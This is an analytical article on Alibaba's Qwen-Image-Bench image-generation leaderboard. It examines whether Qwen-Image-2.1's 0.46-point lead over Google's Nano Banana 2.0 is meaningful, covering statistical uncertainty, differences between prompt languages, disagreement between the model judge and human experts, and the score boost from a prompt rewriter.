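In May 2026, Alibaba tested 18 models on Qwen-Image-Bench twice, once with the Chinese prompts and once with the English ones. The table gives the overall scores from *Qwen-Image-Bench*, plus the score of 60.28 that Alibaba reported for Qwen-Image-2.1 in September.

| Model | Developer | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 64.69 | 65.23 |
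| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Alibaba | 60.28 (probably Chinese) | Unknown |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | Google | 59.82 | 59.59 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | OpenAI | 59.65 | 60.42 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 59.45 | 59.33 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | Alibaba | 57.84 | 57.90 |
| Seedream 5.0 | ByteDance | 57.22 | 57.80 |
| Seedream 4.5 | ByteDance | 56.78 | 56.95 |
| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 56.21 | 56.48 |
| FLUX 2 Max | Black Forest Labs | 55.33 | 56.14 |
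| FLUX 2 Pro | Black Forest Labs | 54.57 | 55.61 |
| GPT Image 1 | OpenAI | 54.07 | 54.24 |
| Qwen Image 2512 | Alibaba | 52.06 | 51.32 |
| Imagen 4.0 Ultra | Google | 51.99 | 52.42 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Tencent | 50.81 | 51.35 |
| Imagen 4.0 | Google | 50.29 | 51.08 |
| Qwen Image | Alibaba | 49.23 | 48.48 |
| Kling Image 2.1 | Kling AI | 48.26 | 48.89 |
| GLM Image | Zhipu AI | 48.19 | 47.86 |

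GPT Image 2 led in May by 4.87 points on Chinese prompts and 4.81 on English ones. Only 0.37 points separated second place from fourth on Chinese prompts. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, Alibaba's best model at the time, came fifth in both languages.

The paper says that the 18 models "naturally separate" into five tiers. The gap below GPT Image 2 is large, but the line between the third and fourth tiers is harder to defend. On English prompts, it separates Seedream 4.0 from FLUX 2 Max, which are 0.34 points apart, while Seedream 5.0 and Seedream 4.5 share a tier despite a gap of 0.85 points.

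The paper also says that only one pair of models changes places within a tier when the prompts are in English, with GPT Image 1.5 overtaking Nano Banana 2.0. But its scores show other changes in rank. Qwen Image 2512 drops from twelfth to fourteenth, and the first Qwen Image from sixteenth to seventeenth. Both are Alibaba models, and both scored about three-quarters of a point lower in English than in Chinese, although 13 of the 18 models scored higher in English.

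### Where the 59.82 comes from

On release day, the Chinese technology news outlet Synced published three scores from Alibaba's launch chart. Its article, *拿下开源生图第一，千问Qwen-Image-2.1把生图卷出新高度* (2026) (roughly, "First in open-source image generation, Qwen-Image-2.1 reaches a new height"), gives 60.28 for Qwen-Image-2.1, 59.82 for Nano Banana 2.0 and 59.65 for GPT Image 1.5.

The two rivals' scores match their Chinese-prompt scores from May to the second decimal place. Alibaba seems to have reused those results, because generating new pictures with the rivals' models would almost certainly have changed the averages by at least a hundredth of a point.

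Reusing old results is normal for a benchmark with a fixed leaderboard, and it avoids generating 1,000 new pictures per rival. But the 0.46-point lead comes from comparing a model released in September with pictures that Google's model had made by May. Google's score wouldn't reflect any changes the company made to its service over the summer.

### Was 60.28 a Chinese-prompt score?

Probably. Synced doesn't give the language, but a fair comparison with two Chinese-prompt scores would need a third.

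Alibaba has quoted a Chinese-prompt score without labeling it before. It reported an overall score of 57.84 for a version of Qwen-Image-2.0 improved with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding better outputs. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro scored the same 57.84 on Chinese prompts and 57.90 on English ones.

No English score for Qwen-Image-2.1 has surfaced. This matters because the competition is different in English, where the model to beat for second place is GPT Image 1.5, at 60.42. The May results suggest three possibilities for Qwen-Image-2.1:

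- If it gained 0.26 points in English, the average change across the 18 models, it would score 60.54 and take second place.
- If it gained 0.06 points, like Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, it would score 60.34 and come third, just behind GPT Image 1.5.
- If it lost about 0.75 points, like Alibaba's two older models, it would score about 59.53 and come fourth, with Nano Banana 2.0 just ahead of it.

The second possibility looks the most likely to me, but only because Qwen Image 2.0 Pro is the most closely related model, and one model is weak evidence.

 

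### "Competitive with OpenAI and Meta"

How well the OpenAI half of Martindale's Tom's Hardware headline holds up depends on which OpenAI model is meant. If 60.28 is a Chinese-prompt score, the distances are:

| Compared with | Difference for Qwen-Image-2.1 |
|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | −4.41 |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | +0.46 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | +0.63 |
| Nano Banana Pro | +0.83 |
| GPT Image 1 | +6.21 |

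"Competitive" is a fair description of Qwen-Image-2.1 compared with GPT Image 1.5, but an exaggeration compared with GPT Image 2. GPT Image 2's lead over Qwen-Image-2.1 is more than nine times as large as Qwen-Image-2.1's lead over Nano Banana 2.0. Qwen-Image-2.1 is slightly closer to Seedream 4.0, which came eighth in May, than to GPT Image 2. If every grade counted equally, Qwen-Image-2.1 would have to turn about 7% of its grades from fails into passes to catch up with GPT Image 2.

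Synced claims more narrowly that the model can now compete with "several" closed models. The only OpenAI score it quotes is for GPT Image 1.5, and OpenAI's newer GPT Image 2.5 has no known score on the test. A reader who saw only the three scores Synced quotes could easily conclude that Alibaba had passed OpenAI.

No score supports the headline's claim about Meta. Alibaba didn't test a Meta model in May, and none of the three launch scores that Synced printed is for one. Without a model name and a score, readers can't tell whether Qwen-Image-2.1 is ahead of Meta or behind it.

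### The lead over other open models

Synced also reports that Qwen-Image-2.1 ranks first among open-source models. Its lead there is much larger than its lead over Google's model, though this result got less attention abroad.

Four of the 18 models in the May test had open weights: Qwen Image 2512, HunyuanImage 3.0, the first Qwen Image and GLM Image. All four finished in the bottom seven. Qwen Image 2512 scored highest of the four on Chinese prompts, with 52.06, which is 8.22 points below Qwen-Image-2.1. In May, a user who wanted to run a model on their own computer had to accept a score at least 12 points below GPT Image 2's, and Qwen-Image-2.1 narrows that gap to 4.41 points.

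The May test didn't cover every open model. It left out Z-Image, which nearly matched the first Qwen-Image on DPG-Bench, so "first among open-source models" means first among those Alibaba chose to test.

### Where Nano Banana 2.0 was ahead in May

Qwen-Image-2.1's total score doesn't show what the model is good at, and no pillar scores for it have surfaced. The closest substitute is the May results for Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, which show what Alibaba had to improve. Each table cell lists the Chinese-prompt score, then the English-prompt score.

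| Model | Quality | Aesthetics | Alignment | Real-world Fidelity | Creative Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 58.65 / 59.09 | 67.53 / 68.48 | 65.85 / 65.78 | 57.38 / 59.40 | 75.23 / 75.34 |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | 54.77 / 54.86 | 61.08 / 62.63 | 62.40 / 61.11 | 54.28 / 54.66 | 67.05 / 64.49 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 55.14 / 55.78 | 60.88 / 62.87 | 61.72 / 61.39 | 53.95 / 55.86 | 66.35 / 67.06 |
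| Nano Banana Pro | 55.67 / 55.30 | 60.26 / 61.38 | 61.25 / 60.30 | 54.07 / 55.91 | 66.23 / 64.54 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | 54.39 / 55.16 | 58.67 / 60.36 | 59.28 / 57.86 | 51.83 / 53.06 | 64.94 / 63.59 |

On Chinese prompts, Nano Banana 2.0 beat Qwen Image 2.0 Pro on all five pillars. Its biggest lead was 3.12 points on Alignment, which measures how well a picture matches the prompt, and its smallest was 0.38 on Quality. On English prompts, the biggest gap was again on Alignment, where Nano Banana 2.0 led by 3.25 points, but Qwen Image 2.0 Pro was 0.30 points ahead on Quality.

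The gaps are much larger on some facets. On Chinese prompts, Nano Banana 2.0 scored 71.97 on Information Visualization and Qwen Image 2.0 Pro scored 58.33. Google's model also led by 7.1 points on Game Design and 5.9 on Logical Resolution. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro scored 3 points higher on drawing animals, though neither model reached 30.

The paper contradicts itself about how well Qwen Image 2.0 Pro handles text. One passage lists Text Accuracy, Font and Comic Creation among the model's weaknesses and calls it imaginative but imprecise in execution. A later passage lists the same three facets among its strengths, with Text Accuracy 11.4 points above the average of Nano Banana 2.0, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro. The scores support the later passage. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro scored 73.35 on Text Accuracy, not far below GPT Image 2's 78.81, and the two practically tied on Storyboard Creation, at 89.36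 and 89.81.

Someone making posters with a lot of Chinese text might therefore have preferred Alibaba's model even in May, when it scored two points lower overall than Nano Banana 2.0.

Qwen-Image-2.1 almost certainly now beats Nano Banana 2.0 on at least one pillar, because its total is higher. It could still be behind on Alignment. Under the pillar weights estimated earlier, it could still trail by 3.12 points there and reach 60.28 by leading on the other four pillars by an average of about 1.7 points. A buyer who cares mostly about prompt following therefore can't assume from the total that Qwen-Image-2.1 is the better model.

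### Alibaba's progress on its own test

Alibaba's models have improved a lot on Chinese prompts. The first Qwen Image, from August 2025, scored 49.23. Qwen Image 2512 added 2.83 points, Qwen Image 2.0 Pro another 5.78, and Qwen-Image-2.1 another 2.44. The total gain was 11.05 points in just over a year, even though Qwen-Image-2.1 has a much smaller generator.

The pillar scores show that the first two steps were quite different:

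| Pillar (Chinese prompts) | Qwen Image | Qwen Image 2512 | Qwen Image 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.44 | 51.76 | 54.39 |
| Aesthetics | 52.25 | 54.74 | 58.67 |
| Alignment | 50.72 | 52.72 | 59.28 |
| Real-world Fidelity | 43.16 | 47.00 | 51.83 |
| Creative Generation | 47.30 | 50.19 | 64.94 |

Qwen Image 2512 improved by 2 to 4 points on every pillar. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro then gained 14.75 points on Creative Generation, more than twice its gain on any other pillar. Much of this gain came from structured pictures. The Storyboard Creation score rose from 28.51 to 53.62 to 89.36 across the three models, and Information Visualization doubled between the second and third, from 29.04 to 58.33.

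Human bodies and faces barely improved. On Anatomical Fidelity, the first Qwen Image scored 7.75, Qwen Image 2512 scored 11.37, and Qwen Image 2.0 Pro dropped slightly to 10.93. Text also got worse for a while, with the Text Rendering score falling from 44.93 for the first Qwen Image to 42.41 for Qwen Image 2512.

Reinforcement learning accounts for part of the later gain. Alibaba reported that this training raised Qwen-Image-2.0's score by 2.61 points, which puts the model at 55.23 beforehand. The improved version has the same score as Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, which suggests they are the same model. If so, reinforcement learning produced nearly half of the 5.78-point improvement over Qwen Image 2512.

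The latest step is harder to interpret because it compares a Pro model with a non-Pro one. The May test used Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, while the 60.28 is for plain Qwen-Image-2.1. Alibaba later released a Pro version of 2.1. 界面's *Qwen-Image-2.1Pro和Turbo API上线千问AI平台* (2026) ("Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro and Turbo APIs go live on the Qwen AI platform") reported on 11 October that developers could use it through Alibaba's paid service, but gave no benchmark score. If the Pro version of 2.1 is stronger than the plain one, comparing Pro with Pro would show a gain of more than 2.44 points.

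## How much a lead of 0.46 points means

Qwen-Image-2.1's 0.46-point lead over Nano Banana 2.0 is too small to show that it makes better pictures. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that size. Switching from Chinese to English prompts often changes the gap between two models by more than that, and human experts have disagreed with Q-Judger about much larger gaps.

In the worked example of the pixel-art game town, correcting one garbled piece of text raised the picture's score by 7.5 points. The overall score averages 1,000 pictures, so that correction would raise it by only 0.0075 points. The 0.46-point lead equals about 61 such corrections, or one correction in every 16 pictures.

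### Could it be luck?

Both models generated images for the same 1,000 prompts, so their scores can be compared prompt by prompt. Qwen-Image-2.1's lead of 0.46 points is the average difference between its score and Nano Banana 2.0's on each prompt. The individual differences vary by far more than 0.46 points, because each model does better on some prompts and worse on others.

If Alibaba had written another 1,000 prompts of the same kind, the average difference would have come out a little higher or lower. The standard error estimates how much it would typically change:

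**Standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of prompts)**

The standard deviation measures how far the individual differences typically lie from their average. If it were 15 points, for example, the standard error would be 15 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.47.

By convention, researchers call a lead statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. Two equally good models would end up at least that far apart only 5% of the time. For a lead of 0.46 points to be significant, the standard deviation of the differences must be at most 0.46 ÷ 1.96 × √1,000, or about 7.4 points.

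That is a strict limit, slightly less than the 7.5 points lost to one text error in the worked example. If the two models earned identical grades on every prompt except for one facet worth 7.5 points, and each won that facet about half the time, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores would be about 7.5, and the lead would just miss the threshold. With two such independent facets per prompt, the standard deviation would be about 10.6.

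| Standard deviation of the differences | Standard error | Lead needed to pass | Chance that equally good models end up at least 0.46 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| 7.4 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 15% |
| 15 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 1.24 | 47% |

The standard deviation of the differences between the two models' scores is probably between 10 and 20 points. A rough check uses a mix of 20% fails, 50% passes and 30% excels, which averages 60 points. If each of the game town's seven grades were drawn at random from that mix, the picture scores would have a standard deviation of about 15 points, and the differences between two models about 21. Real differences should vary less, because a hard prompt lowers both models' scores and some facets, such as Resolution, nearly always get a pass. But they would have to vary only about a third as much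 as in the random mix for the lead to be statistically significant. At a standard deviation of 15, Alibaba would need about 4,100 prompts to confirm a lead this small.

*Qwen-Image-Bench* gives each model a single score per language, with no error range, and reports no repeated runs. There is no known error range for the 60.28 either. Outsiders could use Q-Judger's published answers from May to calculate the standard deviation for some comparisons, such as Nano Banana 2.0 against GPT Image 1.5, but not for the disputed 0.46-point lead.

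*Scalable Question-Centric Text-to-Image Evaluation* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open models on another benchmark, with 6,573 prompts, and used a method called bootstrapping to check how much the ranking depended on which prompts happened to be in the test. It recalculated the scores 2,000 times, each time on a new set of prompts drawn at random from the originals, with repeats allowed. This separated 68 of the 78 pairs of models, but not the top two, FLUX.2-dev and ERNIE-Image, which were 0.042 points apart. FLUX.2-dev came first in only 55.2% of the draws.

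The ten smallest gaps in Zhao and colleagues' English results are all around 0.6 points or less. If those are the ten undecided pairs, a model needed a lead of roughly 0.6 points to be reliably told apart from another, even with more than six times as many prompts as Alibaba used. With 1,000 prompts and the same spread in scores, it would need about 1.5 points. That figure doesn't carry over exactly to Qwen-Image-Bench, because Zhao and colleagues score pictures differently, with yes/no questions and a character-by-character check of any text. But it suggests that half a point is a very small lead for a test of this size.

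### New pictures from the same prompts

Q-Judger's fixed settings control only the grading, so this uncertainty remains. If Alibaba ran both models again on the same 1,000 prompts, they would produce different pictures and their scores would change slightly.

Several researchers have measured this effect on other tests by changing the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) tested three image models on DPG-Bench with ten seeds each, with and without a new generation method. The standard deviation of the average score across seeds ranged from 0.11 to 0.34 points. If scores on Qwen-Image-Bench varied by the same amount, the smallest lead unlikely to be due to chance would be somewhere between 0.30 and 0.94 points. A lead of 0.46 would be large enough only if the variation were near the low end of the measured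 range.

*PROPS* (2026) tested Qwen-Image-2.1 itself, though on a very different task: whether image and video generators can keep the current look of a prop. Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 2.5, 2.9 and 3.0 with three seeds, a range of half a point. These scores are very low, and scores so close to zero have little room to vary. FLUX.3-klein, which averaged 30.0, had a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

In *VisualPrompter* (2025), two models' average scores barely changed across five seeds on more than a thousand prompts, and the paper calls the seed's influence "statistically negligible". In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025), however, two automatic metrics ranked the same models differently depending on the seed, with 1,000 prompts. Both results can be right, because a tiny change in the averages can reverse the order of two models that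 are almost level but doesn't matter when one is far ahead.

Text quality may be especially sensitive to the seed. *TIQA* (2026), a study of text quality in generated images, compares five pictures per prompt from each model. Seedream 4.5 and Z-Image-Turbo often scored high on average but varied widely between pictures, while the older SDXL was worse but more consistent. Scores differ more between models on Text Accuracy than on any other facet of Qwen-Image-Bench, so an unlucky set of images with badly rendered text could lower a good model's score by a noticeable part of a point.

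Repeated runs would only show whether Qwen-Image-2.1 wins again on Alibaba's prompts, but buyers want to know whether it would win on their own prompts. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs of one model. It warns against using them to decide whether two models differ, because the choice of test items is the larger source of uncertainty. The standard error calculated from prompt-by-prompt differences covers both the choice of prompts and the random variation between runs, since each difference includes the random variation in the images generated for that prompt.

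### What a change of language does

Alibaba's May results in Chinese and English provide a direct test of how stable small gaps are.

Nano Banana 2.0 led GPT Image 1.5 by 0.17 points in Chinese but trailed it by 0.83 in English, where GPT Image 1.5 scored 0.77 points higher than in Chinese and Nano Banana 2.0 scored 0.23 lower. This one-point change in the gap is more than twice Qwen-Image-2.1's lead. Nano Banana 2.0 was ahead on four of the five pillars in Chinese and on none in English. The largest change was in Creative Generation, where its lead of 0.70 points became a deficit of 2.57.

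The *Qwen-Image-Bench* paper attributes the reversal to GPT Image 1.5's strength in rendering text and following prompts in English. The part about following prompts is doubtful, because GPT Image 1.5 scored slightly lower on Alignment in English (61.39) than in Chinese (61.72). It overtook Nano Banana 2.0 on Alignment only because Nano Banana 2.0's score fell further.

The 18 models form 153 pairs, and the gap changed by more than 0.46 points between languages for 84 of them, so this pair isn't unusual. Some of that change may be due to chance, since Alibaba generated new pictures for the English prompts. Either way, a gap of this size often disappears when the models are run again on translated versions of the same prompts.

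Zhao and colleagues also found that the top model depended on the language. FLUX.2-dev narrowly led their English ranking, while ERNIE-Image led the Chinese one by 0.43 points over Z-Image Base and by almost a point over FLUX.2-dev. Lettering explains much of the change for some models. For example, FLUX.2-Klein-9B's text score fell from 72.3 in English to 61.0 in Chinese. The first Qwen-Image, by contrast, scored 0.83 points higher overall in Chinese than in English, close to the 0.75-point difference that Alibaba reported for the same model on its own test.

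Liang and colleagues point out that Chinese characters require precision in each stroke, while long English passages require more complicated typography. A model can be good at one and mediocre at the other, so it makes sense that language matters so much when an image includes text.

Since 60.28 is probably a Chinese-prompt score, an English-speaking designer can't assume that the lead exists in English at all.

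### Where human experts disagree with Q-Judger

Even if Qwen-Image-2.1 reliably scored higher, people might not prefer its pictures. To test Q-Judger, Alibaba asked senior expert reviewers to rate pictures from the 18 models from 1 to 10 on each pillar. It then ranked the models by their average ratings and compared that ranking with Q-Judger's.

It measured the agreement with Spearman rank correlation, which uses only the models' places in the two rankings. A value of 1 means that the order is identical, 0 means that there is no relationship, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is:

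**ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))**

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. For the Chinese prompts, the squared differences add up to 74, so the correlation is 1 − 444 ÷ 5,814, or 0.92. For the English prompts they add up to 96, which gives 0.90. Correlations for individual pillars range from 0.86 to 0.92.

The paper prints only one set of expert ratings and doesn't give the language of the prompts used to make the rated pictures. That set reproduces both overall correlations, so the English figure may compare Q-Judger's grades for pictures made from English prompts with expert ratings of pictures made from Chinese prompts.

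A correlation of 0.92 is high, but most of it comes from easy comparisons, such as the one between GPT Image 2, which both the experts and Q-Judger put first, and GLM Image, which both put last. Mistakes between models ranked next to each other hardly affect the figure. If a judge agreed with the experts except that it swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down to seventeenth with eighteenth, it would get all nine of those close comparisons wrong and still have a correlation of 0.98.

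The top of the table shows what the correlation can hide:

| Model | Expert rating (out of 10) | Q-Judger, Chinese prompts | Q-Judger, English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 9.10 | 64.69 | 65.23 |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | 8.71 | 59.82 | 59.59 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 8.63 | 59.45 | 59.33 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 7.43 | 59.65 | 60.42 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | 6.99 | 57.84 | 57.90 |

On Chinese prompts, Q-Judger scored Nano Banana 2.0, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro within 0.37 points of one another, with GPT Image 1.5 slightly ahead of Nano Banana Pro. The experts rated the two Nano Banana models nearly equal and GPT Image 1.5 clearly worse, 1.20 points below Nano Banana Pro. The disagreement was largest on the Quality pillar, where the experts gave 8.87 to Nano Banana 2.0 and 7.37 to GPT Image 1.5, but Q-Judger gave GPT Image 1.5 the higher score.

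Models that scored just under 60 with Q-Judger received expert ratings from 7.43 to 8.71, so we can't tell from Qwen-Image-2.1's score of 60.28 whether experts would rate it closer to Google's two models or to GPT Image 1.5. No expert ratings of Qwen-Image-2.1 have been found.

Q-Judger and the experts put 139 of the 153 pairs in the same order on Chinese prompts and 14 in the opposite order. Some of those 14 pairs had large gaps in Q-Judger's scores. Q-Judger scored FLUX 2 Max 5.04 points above Imagen 4.0, but the experts slightly preferred Imagen 4.0. It also scored Seedream 4.0 higher than Qwen Image 2512 by 4.15 points, but the experts rated Qwen Image 2512 higher by 0.65 points.

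Small gaps are still somewhat informative. The experts agreed with Q-Judger's order for five of the six pairs that were within 0.46 points of each other on Chinese prompts, and for six of the nine within 0.6 points. That's better than guessing, which would get half right on average, but nine pairs are too few to establish how much better. The expert ratings also have no error ranges, so Google's two models, which are 0.08 points apart, may be tied.

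### Model judges and close contests

Research on other model judges helps explain how Q-Judger can rank a wide field well and still be unreliable for near-ties. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied three models that graded answers to questions about images on a scale from 1 to 5. The judges gave exactly the same grade as humans only 32–34% of the time. For one judge, the range around its grade had to span about 2.1 points for questions on aesthetics and 3.5 for infographics to include the human grade about 90% of the time. The full scale spans only 4 points.

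Q-Judger should do better than that because it was trained specifically for this task, and at least three people graded each of its training pictures. Kumar and colleagues found that the ranges were 4.5 times narrower on a set of image captions with cleaner labels from several people. Averaging over 1,000 pictures also helps, because a judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out.

Consistent mistakes don't cancel out. Liang and colleagues warn that models used as judges often approve misspelt text in pictures. If Q-Judger missed 61 more text errors, each worth 7.5 points, in one model's pictures than in the other's, that alone could account for the lead. *Qwen-Image-Bench* reports how well Q-Judger ranks models but not how often its individual grades match a person's, so the risk is hard to estimate.

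The way Alibaba averages grades can increase the effect of a mistake. Zhao and colleagues compared giving every question within a skill equal weight with first averaging the questions for each prompt. With 1,000 prompts, averaging by prompt raised the effect of one judging error on a short prompt by 48% in English and 42% in Chinese. Alibaba also averages within each picture before combining the pictures, so a mistake counts for more when few facets apply.

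A judge's errors can also make a gap look smaller than it is. The three judges that Kumar and colleagues studied scored poor answers too high and good answers too low, which pushed the scores towards the middle. If Q-Judger does this too, the true difference between Qwen-Image-2.1 and Nano Banana 2.0 could be larger than 0.46 points. That might explain why Q-Judger scored GPT Image 1.5 and Google's models almost the same when the experts saw a clear difference. But the gap would be just as uncertain, and it would be no clearer which model is really ahead.

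Studies of other tests give mixed evidence on whether another judge would have picked the same winner. *Blending Concepts* (2026), which tests whether models can draw visual metaphors, graded the pictures with both Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4. The two judges put the top five models in the same order, with GPT Image 1.5 first and Nano Banana 2 second. *KnowVis* (2026), a test of world knowledge in pictures, repeated its grading with the original judge and with two others. The new rankings had correlations of about 0.93 with the first, and no model moved more than two places.

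A change of two places is small across a whole leaderboard, but it would be enough to reorder the models around Qwen-Image-2.1, which is only 0.83 points ahead of Nano Banana Pro, three places below. "Level with" would describe the result better than the "beats" in Martindale's headline.

### Gaps that are large enough

The benchmark is still useful. Tongyi Lab stresses that the same five models led in both languages, and this result is much more reliable than the order of the models just behind GPT Image 2.

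Chance could reasonably explain GPT Image 2's 4.41-point lead over Qwen-Image-2.1 only if the differences between their scores on each prompt had a standard deviation of about 71 points, which is unrealistically high. Even with a standard deviation of 20, the lead is seven standard errors.

Switching between Chinese and English is unlikely to close the gap either. Among all 153 pairs of models in May, the largest change in the gap between two models from one language to the other was 1.79 points, for FLUX 2 Pro and the first Qwen Image. GPT Image 2 came first on all five pillars in both languages, and the experts also ranked it first on all five.

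The experts saw a smaller advantage for GPT Image 2 than Q-Judger's scores might suggest. They rated it only 0.39 points above Nano Banana 2.0, about a third of the gap between Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 1.5. They haven't rated Qwen-Image-2.1, so their ratings support GPT Image 2's lead over it only indirectly. The order is fairly certain, but it's less certain how much better GPT Image 2's pictures would look to a person.

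Alibaba's other comparisons are better supported than its claim about Google. The choice of prompts could plausibly explain Qwen-Image-2.1's 2.44-point gain over Qwen Image 2.0 Pro only if the per-prompt score differences had a standard deviation of at least about 39. Qwen-Image-2.1's 8.22-point lead over Qwen Image 2512 is larger than the gap between any two models that the experts and Q-Judger ranked in opposite orders.

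## Whether the test favours Alibaba, and what outsiders have measured

Alibaba almost certainly got the score of 60.28 by pairing Qwen-Image-2.1 with a second model that rewrites prompts. On the benchmark's prompts as written, the image model scores 54.36, more than five points below Google's Nano Banana 2.0. Outside voters also prefer Google's model. But there is little sign that Q-Judger itself favours Alibaba's models, because its May ranking closely matches that of an independent arena.

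### The rewriter behind the score

The lower figure comes from the Qwen team itself. In October, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-PE*, described a "prompt enhancer", a language model that turns a request into a detailed description of a picture and chooses the picture's proportions. They gave Qwen-Image-2.1 prompts from several such rewriters and scored the results on Qwen-Image-Bench:

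| Rewriter | Developer | Qwen-Image-2.1's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.36 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1-PE-7B | Tencent | 55.96 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1-PE-32B | Tencent | 57.13 |
| ERNIE-Image-PE | Baidu | 58.70 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | Alibaba | 59.59 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein PE | Black Forest Labs | 59.90 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Google | 60.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 60.10 |
| Qwen-Image-PE-9B | Alibaba | 60.28 |
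| Qwen-Image-PE-397B (internal) | Alibaba | 62.17 |

The score with Qwen-Image-PE-9B is 60.28, the same as the launch figure. The same results table repeats the rivals' Chinese-prompt scores from May, so 60.28 is even more likely to be a Chinese-prompt score.

The rewriter adds 5.92 points to Qwen-Image-2.1's score, about 13 times its lead over Google's Nano Banana 2.0. With Qwen-3.8-Max, Alibaba's general-purpose model, as the rewriter instead, Qwen-Image-2.1 would have finished 0.23 points behind Nano Banana 2.0.

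Using a rewriter is fair, because Alibaba has released the 9B version and anyone who downloads both models can work the same way. But the rewriter adds about 9 billion parameters to the roughly 15 billion in the image generator and text encoder. At about 24 billion parameters, the system that scored 60.28 is more than three times the size of the "minuscule 7B parameter model" in the full headline of Martindale's article.

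It's harder to say whether the comparison with Google was fair. Google may rewrite prompts inside its own service, in which case both models' scores benefit from rewriting. If it doesn't, Nano Banana 2.0 might also score higher with a rewriter, but nobody has published a test of this.

Closed models can benefit from prompt rewriting. In *GenOlympiad*, which uses very hard prompts with checkable answers, rewriting by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT Image 2.5's score from 14.9 to 33.0 out of 100. Much of the gain came on prompts that require a calculation before drawing, such as dice that must add up to a given total. Another rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, raised the score only to 15.1.

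The pillar scores, which were missing from the launch coverage, show what the rewriter changes:

| Pillar | Qwen-Image-2.1 alone | With Qwen-Image-PE-9B | Nano Banana 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 55.09 | 57.28 | 54.77 |
| Aesthetics | 54.47 | 62.48 | 61.08 |
| Alignment | 54.59 | 60.72 | 62.40 |
| Real-world Fidelity | 51.38 | 54.47 | 54.28 |
| Creative Generation | 54.47 | 66.36 | 67.05 |

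Even with the rewriter, Qwen-Image-2.1 trails Google's model by 1.68 points on Alignment. Its overall lead comes mainly from Quality and Aesthetics. Without the rewriter, it leads only on Quality, by 0.32 points.

Qwen-Image-2.1's lead over other open models also depends on the rewriter. It scored 8.22 points more than Qwen Image 2512, the best open model in the May test, but only 2.30 points more without the rewriter. Without it, Qwen-Image-2.1 also scored 3.48 points less than Qwen Image 2.0 Pro. This comparison may be unfair to the newer model, because Qwen-Image-2.0 came with its own module for expanding prompts, and it's unclear whether Alibaba used that module for the May score.

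### How a maker's test can favour its own models

Alibaba was involved in every stage of the benchmark. One of its language models helped draft the prompts, its team chose the criteria and recruited the graders, and Q-Judger was developed from a Qwen model.

A judge related to the image model could make the same errors. Qwen-Image-2.1 uses one Qwen model to read prompts, the rewriter is built on another, and Q-Judger is built on a third. If all three misinterpreted a phrase in the same way, Qwen-Image-2.1 could draw the wrong thing and Q-Judger could still pass it. Training Q-Judger on human grades should reduce this risk, but it may not have corrected every error inherited from the underlying Qwen model.

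Blind grading kept the graders from knowingly favouring Alibaba, but Alibaba set the questions they answered. A company that decides what counts as a good image can favour its own strengths without acting in bad faith. The score includes Storyboard Creation, on which Qwen Image 2.0 Pro did very well, but not consistency between several images.

Developers can also tune a model to the test, because the prompts and the judge are public. Any company can generate the pictures, see where Q-Judger marks them down and train the model to score higher. *Qwen-Image-Bench* encourages something close to this by offering the test as "a trustworthy optimization signal" for developing image models. A model's scores may then rise faster than its pictures improve, and something similar has already happened with GenEval.

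Alibaba and Google could both tune their models to the test, but Alibaba had it first, and many of the same people work on Alibaba's image models and the test. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* lists 28 authors, 21 of whom also signed the benchmark paper.

### Did Alibaba train its models on Q-Judger?

The test probably doesn't favour Qwen-Image-2.0. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, published in June, explains how the team used reinforcement learning to improve the model. It made a group of pictures for each prompt, other models called reward models scored them, and training then made pictures like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

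Three reward models scored the generated pictures. One checked whether each picture matched its prompt, another judged aesthetics, and the third judged portraits, including whether faces were attractive and hands had the right number of fingers. Alibaba built all three from Qwen models that interpret images.

These reward models look different from Q-Judger. They score pictures from 1 to 5, while Q-Judger uses three grades. The report also describes separate human ratings for training them and mentions Q-Judger only as the grader used afterwards. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes reward models built from "distinct human preference annotation datasets".

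The anatomy results also suggest that Q-Judger and the training reward scored pictures differently. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro is very likely the version improved with reinforcement learning, which included training on portraits, yet it scored only 10.93 on Anatomical Fidelity. Q-Judger must have failed at least 81% of the pictures it graded on that facet. The score would probably have been higher if Q-Judger had supplied the portrait reward.

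The model's overall benchmark score rose 2.61 points to 57.84. Its scores for Creative Generation and Real-world Fidelity rose more, by 6.72 and 4.29 points, though none of the three reward models directly targeted either pillar.

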